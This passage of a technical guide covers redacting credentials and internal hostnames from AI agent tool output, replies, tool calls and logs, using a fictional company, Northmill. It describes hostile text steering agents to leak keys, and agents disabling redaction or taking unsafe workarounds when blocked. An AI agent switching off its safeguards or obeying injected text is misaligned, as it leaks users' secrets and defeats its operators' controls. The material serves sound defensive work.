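| Base64 | `harbour42` | `aGFyYm91cjQy` |
| Base64 of `app:harbour42` | `harbour42` | `YXBwOmhhcmJvdXI0Mg==` |

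**JSON fields.** Developers sometimes store several credentials in one JSON secret. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, warns that GitHub Actions no longer recognises a value once a workflow has extracted it from the JSON. GitHub therefore advises against structured data in secrets, and in an older guide, it recommends a separate secret for each sensitive value. The code of Airflow, a program that schedules data-processing jobs, instead goes through the structure and registers the fields whose names are on a list of sensitive names. Like the assignment rules in format matching, this misses a password stored under a name that isn't on the list.

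**Multi-line keys.** A redactor can't match a whole PEM block if it searches one line at a time or if the log has a timestamp at the start of each line. Registering each line of the key separately solves both problems. The redactor should not register the BEGIN and END lines, which are the same in many keys, and the last line of key data may be too short to replace safely.

**Escaping.** When a shell prints a variable, it may add characters to mark quotation marks, dollar signs or ampersands as ordinary text. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs* describes this as a problem for format matching. It also defeats exact-value matching, because the printed text differs from the stored secret. Shell escaping leaves hexadecimal keys unchanged because they contain none of these characters. URL encoding affects more keys, since it also changes the slashes and plus signs that are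 common in Base64 text.

**Truncation.** Executors often shorten long output before giving it to the model. If the cut falls inside a secret, the remaining part won't match the known value. In the table's example, only six hexadecimal characters of the Northmill key are missing, which leaves about 17 million possibilities. The executor can avoid the problem by searching for secrets before shortening the text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a related failure in executors that save the full output to a file and give the model a preview. If the executor redacts only the preview, the agent can still read the secret in the file.

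**Base64.** Some tools routinely encode secrets. CloudBees gives the example of `kubectl`, the command-line tool for the server management system Kubernetes, which returns stored secrets in Base64. Programs that log in to a website with a user name and password often join the two with a colon and encode the result, as in the last row of the table.

**Hashes and signatures.** Sim acknowledges that its matching also misses hashes and signatures made from a secret. A hash of a long random key is of little use to a thief, who cannot recover the key from it. But an attacker can recover a short password like `harbour42` by hashing many guesses and comparing the results. Signed tokens are more dangerous, because anyone who holds a JWT signed with a private key may have access until the token expires. In its older guide, GitHub tells developers to register such a token as a separate secret.

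### Registering variants in advance

When the executor registers a secret, it can also calculate common encoded forms of it and search for those too. GitHub looked for common encodings such as Base64 as well as the original values, according to its older guide. The build service Mint matched only the plain text of a secret, according to RWX's *Secrets Scrubbing*. With the Aho-Corasick algorithm, the extra values take up memory but barely slow the search.

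One encoding can require several variants. Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so the result depends on where the secret starts within a group. The last two rows of the table therefore share no long string, although both contain the same password. To cover every position, the redactor needs three Base64 variants of each secret, and it must trim any characters at the ends that also depend on the neighbouring text.

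Programs can also apply one encoding after another. With five encodings, each secret has five forms after one step and 25 more after two, not counting the different positions in Base64. In March 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a popular add-on for GitHub Actions, and exposed access keys and tokens in build logs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) that the secrets might appear in Base64 encoded twice, a form that the log masking had missed. Registering variants therefore works much better against the predictable changes that ordinary tools make than against an agent that an outsider has steered into disguising a secret.

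In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic agent sessions to measure the benefit of tracking altered forms. Replacing only the credentials themselves still leaked 23.5% of them, because some appeared in pieces or inside longer strings. When the software also linked each secret to its embedded and simple derived forms, none leaked. Exactly one credential had leaked in each session, 200 in total, so the 23.5% probably reflects how the researchers built the test more than how often secrets change form in real work.

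SlotGuard also combines the two kinds of matching. It finds a secret by its format, then stores the value for the rest of the session. An executor that did this could find a bearer token in one output and recognise it in a later one, even without "Authorization: Bearer" in front of it. But it would also repeat its false positives. If an assignment rule mistook the function call in `token = get_token()` for a secret, the executor would then remove `get_token()` from every file the agent opened.

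## Finding internal URLs and network addresses

Northmill's `.env` file also contained the address `http://payments.int.northmill.example:8080`. The format rules for keys wouldn't match it, and the executor wouldn't normally register it, since it isn't a credential. But an outsider who reads it learns that Northmill runs a separate payments service, which port the service uses and how the company names its internal machines. A host called `brightwater-migration` may also reveal a customer, and a host named after an unreleased product reveals the product.

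Xia and Park put host names in a separate class from secret values because host names don't necessarily grant access. Some readers also need the address. For example, a Northmill engineer who asks why a payment test failed needs to know which server refused the connection. Hiding addresses also gives only modest protection. Davies (2026) warns in *A Top-level Domain for Private Use*, a draft for the internet's main standards body, that internal names also leak through log files and email headers, so users shouldn't rely on these names staying confidential.

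### Reserved addresses and names

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, written as four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots. The block `10.0.0.0/8` contains every address with the same first 8 bits, meaning every address whose first number is 10. IPv6, the newer system, uses 128-bit addresses written in hexadecimal with colons. Standards bodies have reserved certain address blocks and domain name endings for local use, so a redactor can recognise them on any network.

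| Block or ending | Use | Does it reveal much? |
|---|---|---|
| `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16` | Private IPv4 networks | Some network layout |
| `fc00::/7` | Unique local addresses, the IPv6 counterpart of the private blocks | Some network layout |
| `127.0.0.0/8`, `::1` | Loopback, a computer's address for itself | Almost nothing |
| `169.254.0.0/16`, `fe80::/10` | Link-local addresses, valid only on one stretch of network | Little |
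| `.local` | Names that devices on a local network agree among themselves | Depends on the name |
| `home.arpa` | Home networks | Depends on the name |
| `.internal` | Private networks in general | Often product or service names |

*Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) sets out the three private IPv4 blocks. Any organisation can use them without asking permission, so many networks have a machine at `10.0.0.5`, and the address alone reveals less than a name would. ICANN, which oversees the internet's domain names, permanently reserved the `.internal` ending on 29 July 2024, according to a letter from its chair (Sinha, 2024). A redactor may also encounter unregistered endings from older networks, such as `.home`, which the IETF's *Special-Use Domain 'home.arpa.'* deprecates.

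IANA's *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009), the official list of reserved blocks, records whether the wider internet can reach each one. A redactor that removed every address the internet can't reach would also remove `192.0.2.0/24` and two other blocks that manuals use for examples. It would remove loopback addresses too, which are the same on every computer and which an agent needs when it starts a test server on its own machine.

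A program on an AWS virtual server can use the link-local address `169.254.169.254` to look up information about that server, including temporary credentials, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. Redacting the address hides nothing, because AWS publishes it and it is the same for every customer. The danger is that the agent sends a request there and receives the credentials in its context. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* also describes the IPv6 version, `fd00:ec2::254`, as link-local, but it is in the unique local block, so software that checks only `fe80::/10` will miss it.

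Reserved endings also cause false positives on names that a coding agent is likely to encounter. A rule for `.local` matches the file name `.env.local`, and a rule for `.internal` matches the start of the Java package name `jdk.internal.misc`.

### Writing a pattern for 172.16.0.0/12

Two of the private IPv4 blocks are easy to match, because their addresses always begin with `10.` or `192.168.`. The third runs from `172.16.0.0` to `172.31.255.255`. Its addresses share their first 12 bits, which cover the number 172 and half of the second number. In binary, the second number therefore starts with 0001 and can end in any four bits, which gives the values 16 to 31. This is one simple condition in binary, but a regular expression reads decimal digits and needs three alternatives, for 16–19, 20–29 and 30–31:

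```
\b172\.(1[6-9]|2[0-9]|3[01])\.[0-9]{1,3}\.[0-9]{1,3}\b
```

The vertical bars separate the alternatives, and `\.` matches a dot. The shorter pattern `172\.16\.` matches only one sixteenth of the block, and the even shorter `172\.` also matches public addresses.

The pattern above still accepts impossible addresses such as `172.20.999.999`. *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005) defines a number from 0 to 255 with five cases: one digit, two digits, 100–199, 200–249 and 250–255. A strict pattern has to spell these out for each of the last two numbers. Ordinary code can avoid this by converting the address to a single number, dividing by 2²⁰ and discarding the remainder. The result is 172 × 16 + 1 = 2,753 for every address in the block and for no other address.

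Neither method can always distinguish an address from a four-part version number. `10.2.0.1` could be a machine or a release of a database driver, and an agent asked to upgrade the driver needs to see the version. Checking the range excludes a Windows version such as `10.0.19045.1`, whose third part is above 255. The word boundary excludes `v10.2.0.1`, because there is no boundary between a letter and a digit. In other cases the redactor has to check the context for clues, such as the word "version" or a package name just before the number.

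### Internal hosts under a public domain

Most internal host names don't have a reserved ending. Davies advises organisations "in almost all cases" to use a subdomain of a public name they control, because such names are unique worldwide. Northmill does this with `payments.int.northmill.example`. That name has the same form as a public address such as `payments.eu.northmill.example`, so Northmill has to give the redactor a list of its internal suffixes.

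The redactor should compare whole labels, which are the parts of a hostname between the dots. If it only checks whether a name ends in `int.northmill.example`, it will also match `print.northmill.example`, which might be the company's public printing service. It can avoid this by requiring the name to be exactly `int.northmill.example` or to end in `.int.northmill.example`.

A suffix list also goes out of date when a team starts using a new subdomain. Northmill could instead list its public hosts, such as its website and customer API, and redact everything else under its domain. A forgotten entry would then break a public link instead of exposing an internal name. The redactor shouldn't check an unknown name by looking it up in the public DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, because the lookup would send the name outside the company.

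Some internal names have no suffix. The host in `http://payments:8080` is almost certainly internal because it contains no dot. But "payments" is ambiguous in the sentence "payments refused the connection", and only a list of host names would help identify it as a host.

### Searching text or parsing URLs

A redactor can search the raw text for these addresses and names, or it can parse each URL and classify its host. Parsing works like this:

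1. Find where the URL starts and ends.
2. Split it into its scheme (such as `https`), authority, path, query and fragment. Berners-Lee gives a regular expression for this.
3. Take the host from the authority, leaving out any user name and password before an `@` and any port number after the host.
4. Decode the host. If it ends in a number, read it as an IPv4 address, as rust-url, a URL parser for the programming language Rust, does.
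5. Compare an address with the reserved blocks, or a name with the reserved endings and the organisation's list.

Parsing a URL helps distinguish addresses from version numbers, since `10.2.0.1` in the host position must be an address. It also finds the right host when other text, such as a user name, comes before it. In Berners-Lee's example, a link seems to lead to a news site, but the site's name is only the user name and the real host is `10.0.0.1`.

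Software that opens links also accepts IP addresses in notations that an ordinary text pattern misses. Berners-Lee lists addresses with fewer than four parts, addresses written as one large number, and parts in octal or hexadecimal. He recommends converting the address to a number and testing that instead of the text. Van Kesteren (2026) adds in *Report a validation error for IPv4 addresses from non-ASCII input* that URL parsers silently convert full-width digits, circled digits and some foreign full stops into ordinary ones. An IPv6 address can also contain an IPv4 address (APNIC, *IPv6 address types*), which a pattern for dotted numbers will miss if it is written entirely in hexadecimal.

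Two correct parsers can disagree about whether a percent-encoded host is an IP address. Percent-encoding writes a character as a percent sign and its hexadecimal code. cpacejo (2018) points out that the URL standard for browsers decodes the host before checking whether it is an IP address, while Berners-Lee's standard treats the same encoded host as a name. A redactor can avoid the problem by hiding the host if either reading makes it internal. Ordinary tools rarely print addresses in any of these forms, so the forms matter mainly when someone is trying to disguise an address. They are a bigger problem for software that decides which servers an agent may contact.

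URL parsing misses the many addresses that appear outside URLs, as in "connection to 10.20.3.7 refused". A redactor can parse the URLs first and then run its patterns on the remaining text.

### URLs that contain secrets

Some URLs grant access because they contain a credential. A user name and password can come before the host, as in `postgres://app:harbour42@db.int.northmill.example`. Berners-Lee deprecated passwords in this position because browsers display URLs and other programs log them, but the practice continues. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2020) quotes a later web standard that mentions its use in command options and configuration files, which coding agents read all the time. The redactor should replace both the user name and the password, since some services accept a token in either place.

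Other URLs carry a token in the query string, the list of named values after the question mark. Caretta's assignment rule would find `token=` there, but unlike a parser, it doesn't stop at the `&` that ends each value, so it would also remove the harmless values that follow.

Signed links are easier to overlook because their hosts are public, so a redactor that only classifies hosts would let them through. The owner of a file in cloud storage can create a signed link, which has a signature in its query string, and anyone who has the link can usually open the file until the link expires.

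OpenTelemetry's *URL*, part of the tracing standard, recommends redacting the values of four parameters by default: `AWSAccessKeyId`, `Signature`, `sig` and `X-Goog-Signature`. The parameter's name stays, so the result looks like `sig=REDACTED`. The list omits `X-Amz-Signature`, the signature parameter in AWS's current signed links. Matching is case-sensitive, so `Sig` would also get through. A custom list replaces the default one, so a team that adds a parameter has to include the default four as well to keep redacting them.

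OpenTelemetry also requires software to keep passwords out of the `url.full` field of a trace, but recommends leaving `url.original` unchanged, including any user name and password. An executor that records both fields would therefore save in `url.original` the password it had removed from `url.full`.

Some services put the token in the path instead. Chat services often do this with webhooks, which are addresses that programs use to send messages to a channel. OpenTelemetry asks software to remove sensitive parts of a path if it can identify them. Identifying them usually requires a rule for that service or a registered value.

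### Keeping the useful part

Suppose that a tool at Northmill prints this link to a customer's invoice:

```
https://deploy:harbour42@reports.int.northmill.example:8443/invoices/2026-11?customer=brightwater&format=pdf&sig=5fQ2mXc81LtR
```

The redactor splits the URL and finds a user name and password, a host with an internal suffix, and a signature. For a Northmill engineer, it replaces only the credentials:

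```
https://REDACTED:REDACTED@reports.int.northmill.example:8443/invoices/2026-11?customer=brightwater&format=pdf&sig=REDACTED
```

The engineer can see which server and which report the agent used, and can open the report with their own account. An outside reader should see less:

```
https://REDACTED/invoices/2026-11?customer=REDACTED&format=pdf&sig=REDACTED
```

This version hides the host, the port and the customer's name. The redactor can recognise the name only if Northmill has listed `customer` as a sensitive parameter. The path still shows that the link led to an invoice for November 2026.

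The redactor should parse each URL before any other rule changes it. If exact-value matching ran first and replaced a URL's password with OpenHands' placeholder, `<secret-hidden>`, the URL would contain angle brackets. Berners-Lee describes these as a common way to mark where a URL begins and ends, so a URL finder might stop at the placeholder and miss the internal host after it.

### Rules that depend on the reader

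In 1996, Rekhter and colleagues suggested that a company run two DNS servers from the same data, one with all its addresses for internal use and one with only the public ones for everyone else. Warp, a terminal program, can also hide more from other people than from the user. Its redactor covers IP addresses as well as common tokens. According to Warp's *Don’t accidentally leak secrets from your terminal*, users can reveal or copy a masked value on their own screen. If they redact output that they share through a link, Warp irreversibly replaces the value with asterisks.

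An executor can apply the same idea if the audience for each text is known. Removing an internal link from a reply to a customer does little harm, since the link normally wouldn't open outside Northmill's network, but an engineer would lose a working link. The audience may also be wider than expected, because an engineer can forward a reply to a customer and a private ticket can become public. Redacting for the widest group that could read the text is safer, but engineers then lose their links in every ticket they share with customers. Northmill could instead keep the full version in an internal note and post the redacted one publicly.

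Signed links reverse this trade-off. If a customer asks for an invoice and the agent replies with a signed link, redacting the signature makes the reply useless because the customer needs it to open the file. Northmill could exempt links that an approved tool created for that customer, make them expire quickly and still redact the signature in logs and traces.

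## Where the executor redacts and what it puts in place of a match

An executor can redact text as it passes from a tool into the context, from the model to the user, from the model to a tool, and from the session into a log or trace. It can apply the same rules at all four points, but redacting a secret or internal URL at one point doesn't remove it from places it has already reached.

### Tool results

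The most useful place for a filter is between a tool and the context. A secret that the executor removes there doesn't reach the model provider, and the model can't repeat it later. Hermes Agent, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, has a filter there. According to Nous Research's *Configuration*, the filter redacts strings that look like keys, tokens or passwords before tool output enters the context or the logs. It can't undo what the tool has already done. If Northmill's debugging script saved the payment key to a file before printing it, the file still contains the key.

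Condukt, a library for building agents, redacts a little later, just before it sends each request to the provider. The stored session history keeps the original text, so anyone who can open it can read the secrets. Before storing tool results, though, Condukt removes any secrets that it supplied to the session. It doesn't redact the system prompt or the project's instruction files, because it treats them as the developer's own text. But developers do paste working keys into such files, as Radware found, and Condukt would send those keys to the provider.

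A company can also put the filter in a proxy between its agents and the provider. One proxy can cover many agents, but Xia and Park point out that it receives only the finished requests and can't observe how each agent runs its tools. A proxy therefore can't easily put a real value back before a tool needs it. They recommend proxies as a last line of defence.

Filtering early also helps keep secrets out of the model's reasoning, where they can be hard to remove. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, offers a filter that redacts personal data and secrets from each request before it reaches the model. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* explains that the filter skips the reasoning from earlier steps, because the provider signs it and any change would invalidate the signature. A key that the model has already repeated in its reasoning therefore can't be filtered out of later requests.

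### Replies to the user

A filter on replies protects the people who read them, such as a customer who asks Northmill's support agent about a failed payment. By the time it runs, the provider has already processed the secret, and earlier tool calls may have sent it elsewhere. The filter is still worth having because it can catch secrets that entered by a route nobody searched, such as the system prompt. Neither Condukt nor Grafana's request filter checks replies, so a developer has to add a separate check that runs after the model has finished.

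### Arguments of outgoing calls

A filter on tool calls can stop a secret from reaching another company's server, a file or a commit. GitGuardian provides one for the coding tools Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot in VS Code. It uses hooks, which are points where a coding tool runs another program and can let it block the next step. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* describes three of them:

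1. Before a user's message goes to the model, the scanner searches it and can block it.
2. Before a tool runs, the scanner searches the command, file read or MCP call and can block it.
3. After a tool has run, the scanner searches the output but can only send the developer a desktop notification.

Suppose an agent runs Northmill's debugging script. The command contains no secret, so the second hook lets it through. The output contains several secrets. The third hook may detect some of them and notify the developer, who can then replace the exposed keys, but it doesn't keep them from the model. To keep secrets out of the context, Northmill would also need a filter that rewrites tool output.

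A call can also send a secret without containing its value. If a command refers to `$DB_PASSWORD`, searching the command for the value `harbour42` finds nothing. Hermes Agent also looks for web requests whose body includes a credential file or a variable with a name like "password" or "key", and treats them as dangerous commands that may need the user's approval. It doesn't flag a key in an `Authorization` header, since programs normally log in that way.

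### Logs and traces

A filter on logs protects the secret from people who can read the logs, but the provider and any tools have already received it. Grafana's toolkit for developers redacts a trace before exporting it, so any secret it recognises never reaches Grafana. The monitoring service LangWatch redacts traces on arrival, before storing them, according to its *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces*. The secret still leaves the company, but LangWatch doesn't keep it. LangWatch redacts by default, while developers have to turn on redaction in Grafana's toolkit.

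Grafana's toolkit applies stricter rules to tool data than to the model's own text. It searches the model's text and reasoning only for formats that rarely cause false positives, such as vendor prefixes. In tool arguments, tool results and system prompts, it also looks for assignments such as `PASSWORD=` and `KEY=`. It would therefore probably redact the Northmill key in the script's output but miss it if the model quoted the same line in its explanation. By default it doesn't search users' messages, to avoid removing something a user pasted on purpose.

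Grafana's documentation is inconsistent about text the model generates. It describes the lighter search above, but also lists as a limitation that this text reaches traces unmodified. A team that relies on this filter should test it with a dummy key.

Hermes Agent applies assignment rules to the output of commands that list environment variables, but not to other terminal output, where they would damage harmless lines such as `MAX_TOKENS=100`. It therefore would not redact the line `DB_PASSWORD=harbour42` in the output of Northmill's script.

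### Secrets split across a stream

Many executors show a reply while the model is still writing it, passing on each small chunk of text as it arrives. A filter that searches each chunk separately will miss a secret split across two chunks.

To catch a secret that arrives in pieces, the executor can search all the text it has so far, redact any matches, and send on everything except the last L − 1 characters, where L is the length of the longest secret it is looking for. If a secret has only partly arrived, at most L − 1 of its characters are in the text, and they are at the end, so the executor doesn't send them.

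Suppose that the only registered secret is `harbour42`. It has nine characters, so the executor holds back eight:

| Chunk that arrives | Text the executor searches | Text it sends on | Text it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `login as app with harb` | `login as app with harb` | `login as app w` | `ith harb` |
| `our42 refused` | `ith harbour42 refused` | `ith [REDACTED]` | ` refused` |
| End of reply | ` refused` | ` refused` | Nothing |

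Without the delay, the executor would have sent `harb` and then `our42`, and the user would have seen the whole password. If a pattern ends with a word boundary, the executor must hold back one more character, because the match also depends on the character after the secret.

Long secrets make the delay noticeable. GitHub's new app tokens have about 520 characters, so an executor that looks for one of them would always be several lines behind. With exact-value matching, the executor can hold back less, because the Aho-Corasick algorithm tracks whether the latest characters could be the start of a registered secret. After the first chunk above, only `harb` could be the start of one, so the executor can send the rest immediately. Most ordinary text then passes with almost no delay.

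This method doesn't work for patterns of unlimited length, because there is no L. The pattern that GitHub recommends for its app tokens requires at least 36 characters after `ghs_` and sets no maximum. The executor instead needs a rule for where a match starts and ends:

1. When `ghs_` appears, stop sending text.
2. If a character that can't be part of a token arrives before the 36th, release the text, since it isn't a token.
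3. If 36 suitable characters arrive, send a placeholder and discard everything up to the first character that can't be part of the token.

The executor can handle a private key the same way, from its BEGIN line to its END line. If the stream stops in the middle of the key, nothing leaks. The executor also needs a limit on how much it discards, because otherwise a reply that only quotes a BEGIN line would lose all the text after it.

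Grafana doesn't yet scan streams chunk by chunk, and its check on replies waits for the complete response. LangWatch searches large traces in slices and says it catches credentials that cross from one slice to the next. Tool results usually reach the model whole, so streaming mainly affects replies and live terminal output.

### Labels, masks and false values

The executor has to replace each secret it finds. The table shows four ways to do this for the Northmill key `nm_live_9f3c71e0b8a24d65`.

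| Replacement | Example | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | `[SECRET]` | Reveals nothing about the value | Two different keys look the same |
| Typed label | `[REDACTED:api-key]` | The model knows what was there | Readers learn which kind of credential is in use |
| Partial mask | `nm_liv...4d65` | A developer can tell which key it is | Exposes part of the key and may look like a real one |
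| False value | `nm_live_5a0b8e47c2d1936f` | Fits wherever the real key fits | People and scanners may also take it for a real key |

Labels can be enough when the model only has to explain something. Condukt's typed labels, for example, show the model that a text contained an email address without revealing the address. Typed labels also help someone reading a trace see which credential to replace.

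Hermes Agent partially masks tokens in its logs, keeping the first six and last four characters. It completely hides tokens shorter than 18 characters. For the Northmill key, the mask exposes only four of the 16 random characters, because the first six characters of the key belong to the prefix. The 12 hidden characters leave about 280 trillion possibilities, so the mask is reasonably safe for long random keys.

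An agent may need a redacted value later in a task. Grafana's request filter replaces every match with the word `redact` and keeps no record of the original, so an agent can't use the value in a later call. To restore values, an executor has to give each one a distinct placeholder, such as a numbered label or a false value, and store the pairs. The advantage of a false value is that the model can write a normal command with it, and the executor swaps in the real key just before the command runs.

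Restoring a value can also leak it. If hostile text causes the agent to send a stand-in key to an outsider's server, an executor that restores keys in every outgoing call will send the real one. The agent platform OpenClaw therefore ties each credential to a particular host and inserts the real value only in requests to that host. It also blocks requests that contain a stand-in it doesn't recognise.

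### Placeholders that overwrite real keys

Redaction can damage files that an agent edits. Suppose that a developer asks an agent to change the port in Northmill's `.env` file. The executor redacts the key when the agent reads the file. The agent then writes the whole file back with the new port:

```
PAYMENTS_KEY=[REDACTED:api-key]
PAYMENTS_URL=http://payments.int.northmill.example:9090
```

The port is right, but the payment key is gone, and the next payment will fail.

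This happened in Hermes Agent, whose file tools used to return partial masks such as `ghp_S1...Pn2T` that look like short, real keys. When an agent read a configuration file and saved it again, it replaced the working key with the mask, which the service then rejected. The developers changed the replacement for file contents to `«redacted:ghp_…»`, which no service would issue as a token. An agent could still overwrite a key with this marker, but is less likely to mistake the marker for the real value, and a developer would find the cause sooner.

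Similar damage led Nous Research to turn redaction off by default for a week. According to the release notes for version 0.12.0, quoted in *chore(deps): update dependency nousresearch/hermes-agent to v2026.4.30* (2026), the filter had been corrupting patches and the data that agents sent to other services. A patch usually has to quote the existing lines of a file exactly, so it can fail if the agent saw a placeholder in one of them. The filter also replaced harmless strings that looked like keys. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.13.0 (v2026.5.7)* (2026) lists turning redaction back on by default among the release's most urgent security fixes.

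An executor can prevent most of this damage by searching the arguments of every file-writing call for its own placeholders. If it finds one, it can restore the real value, or refuse the call and tell the agent to edit only the lines it needs to change. Botiverse's *agent-vault*, a skill for editing configuration files, shows the agent a named placeholder when it reads a file and restores the real value when it writes to disk. This works only if the agent uses the skill's commands instead of its ordinary file tools.

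Hermes Agent's file tools can no longer read a project's `.env` file, but the agent can still write to it, according to Nous Research's *Security*. This keeps the agent from copying redaction placeholders back into the file, although an agent that replaces the whole file would still delete keys it has never seen. The agent could also print the file with a shell command, and then only the output filter would protect the keys.

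### SlotGuard

Xia and Park's paper on SlotGuard reports the most thorough test so far of how replacements affect an agent's work. SlotGuard runs on the user's computer, between the agent and the model provider. Xia and Park assume the provider runs the model correctly but may keep the text it receives. They trust the user's computer, its files and the agent's tools. SlotGuard therefore doesn't try to stop prompt injection, and it can't protect a computer that an attacker already controls.

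SlotGuard covers credentials and also text that identifies a person, company or project, such as file paths, host names and email addresses. It works like this:

1. Rules search tool output for both kinds of text. A small language model on the user's computer can also suggest things that are hard to describe in a rule, such as a customer's name in a file name. SlotGuard accepts a suggestion only if the exact text appears in the input.
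2. SlotGuard replaces the private parts of a path but keeps its shape. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, so the model can still see that it is a PDF in a legal folder.
3. It replaces each credential with a random false value of the same format and uses that value for the rest of the session.
4. It records links between a credential and its fragments or simple altered forms, so that it can recognise those too.
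5. When the model calls a tool, SlotGuard checks each placeholder against its records and restores the real value for that call only. The real value doesn't go back into the text for the provider.

With typed labels, 23.5% of the 852 planted credentials leaked, the same share as with false values but without the links from step 4. The full system leaked none. The type of placeholder therefore did not affect how much leaked, and the improvement came entirely from tracking credentials that the test had split into pieces.

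The type of placeholder greatly affected whether the agent could do its work. Xia and Park gave four models the same 200 synthetic tasks with four treatments of the text. One treatment used generic labels, which replaced a path with a word like PATH. Another used typed labels, each with a unique code that the software could turn back into the original.

| Model | No redaction | Generic labels | Typed labels | SlotGuard |
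|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

The 2.5% completion rate probably overstates the harm of ordinary secret redaction. All four models completed exactly 5 of the 200 tasks with generic labels, which suggests that the labels made the other tasks impossible for any model. This is probably because many tasks required a usable file path, and nothing could turn the word PATH back into one. An agent would still see its paths if the executor hid only keys.

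A second test has the same limitation. It used 160 tasks based on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, and measured only whether the model chose the right file. Generic labels scored 0%, typed labels 27% to 37% and SlotGuard 87.5% to 95%. The 160 tasks came from 40 file references, each placed in four different folders, so they are not independent.

The evidence for false credentials in particular is much weaker. In a test of 12 tasks, a small model completed ten with SlotGuard's false values, six with SlotGuard but no false values, and eight with typed labels. With so few tasks, these differences may be due to chance.

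SlotGuard is fast enough for everyday use. Its rules typically take about 14 microseconds per turn, while the optional language model takes about three-quarters of a second. On 30 file names, adding the language model raised the share of sensitive names that SlotGuard found from 40% to 100%, but also produced some false positives.

All the credentials in these tests were planted, and the researchers haven't tried SlotGuard on records of real work. They also didn't compare SlotGuard with commercial secret scanners or test whether a determined reader could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text.

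### Keeping the agent away from the off switch

An agent that can run commands and edit files may also be able to change its own executor's settings. Hostile text could contain an instruction to turn redaction off. The agent might also turn it off without any attack, for example if a login fails because a command contains a placeholder and the agent blames the redactor. In the tests by Jha, Triedman and colleagues, agents often responded to simple obstacles with unsafe workarounds.

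Hermes Agent reads its redaction setting only once, when the program starts, so the model can't turn redaction off in a running session by generating a command that changes the environment variable `HERMES_REDACT_SECRETS`. The program has to load the configuration file before it reads this variable. An earlier version read the variable first and silently ignored users who had turned redaction off in the file. Redaction stayed on for these users, but if the default had been off, the same bug would have left it off for users who had turned it on in the file.

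The fixed setting probably protects only the current session. According to Nous Research, the agent's file tools can't read Hermes Agent's main configuration file but can write to it, and shell commands run with the user's permissions. An agent could therefore turn redaction off in the file for the next session. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes such guards as protection against an agent's honest mistakes and recommends isolation against a hostile agent.

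It is safer to keep the settings where the agent has no permission to change them. Hermes Agent lets an administrator fix chosen settings in a system folder so that ordinary users can't override them. It can also run the agent's commands in a container, a closed environment with only the files the user makes available. The user can leave the configuration file out of it.

The same precaution applies to lists of exceptions. To dismiss a false positive, developers can run a command that makes GitGuardian's scanner ignore its last finding in all future scans. An agent with access to the developer's shell could presumably run that command too, so Northmill should block agents from running it or require a person's approval.

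## How often pattern matching misses secrets or removes harmless text

Redactors use much the same rules as secret scanners, and most figures on how often these rules fail come from tests of scanners.

### Precision, recall and base rates

Recall is the share of real secrets that the software finds. Precision is the share of flagged strings that are real secrets. False negatives lower recall, and false positives lower precision.

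A redactor can have high recall and still be wrong most of the time, because secrets are rare. Take an invented redactor that examines 1,000,000 strings, of which 100 are secrets. It has a recall of 90% and wrongly redacts 0.1% of the harmless strings:

| | Redacted | Left in the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless strings | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Ninety of the redactor's 1,090 redactions remove real secrets, a precision of about 8%. The other 1,000 remove harmless strings, even though the redactor leaves 99.9% of harmless strings alone.

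The low precision comes from the base rate, which is the share of all strings that are secrets (here 1 in 10,000). If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of harmless strings that the software wrongly flags, then:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Perfect recall would raise the precision in this example only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%. How common secrets are in the text affects precision even more than the rules do. If the same redactor searched a credentials file in which half the strings were secrets, its precision would be 99.9%, so it makes sense to use broad rules only where secrets are common. Hermes Agent does this by limiting its assignment rules to commands that list environment variables.

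Pattern matching also flags a lot of harmless text in real code. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes SecretBench, a collection of possible secrets from 818 public GitHub repositories. Its makers found the candidates with 761 regular expressions and then labelled them by hand. Of the 97,479 candidates, 15,084 were real secrets, a precision of 15%. Most of the others were random strings and identifiers such as Git commit IDs.

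### Nine scanners on public code

Basak and colleagues ran five open-source and four commercial scanners on the SecretBench repositories. Gitleaks had the highest recall, at 88%, followed by SpectralOps at 67% and TruffleHog at 52%. GitHub's own scanner had the highest precision, at 75%, followed by Gitleaks at 46% and an unnamed commercial product at 25%. For every 100 secrets in the code, Gitleaks missed 12 and raised about 103 false alarms. GitHub's scanner was not among the top three for recall, so it found at most 52 of every 100.

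The researchers blamed the false positives on overly general regular expressions and poor use of entropy. Scanners missed secrets because they had faulty expressions, lacked rules or skipped certain file types.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the scanners have changed a great deal since 2023. They also overstate how well format matching works. SecretBench contains only secrets that one of its 761 regular expressions had found, so a password that matched none of them could not count as a miss. Private keys, which are easy to recognise, make up 38% of the real secrets, while passwords make up 1%.

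The third reason matters only for redaction. Scanners often report a secret with some surrounding code or with parts missing, so Basak and colleagues accepted approximate matches. One of their measures, Jaro-Winkler similarity, runs from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.7 or more as a match. By the standard formula, a scanner that reported only the first half of a key would score about 0.9. That is enough for an alert, since a developer can look at the line and see the whole key, but a redactor that replaced only the first half would leave the rest in the text.

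### Passwords in saved commands

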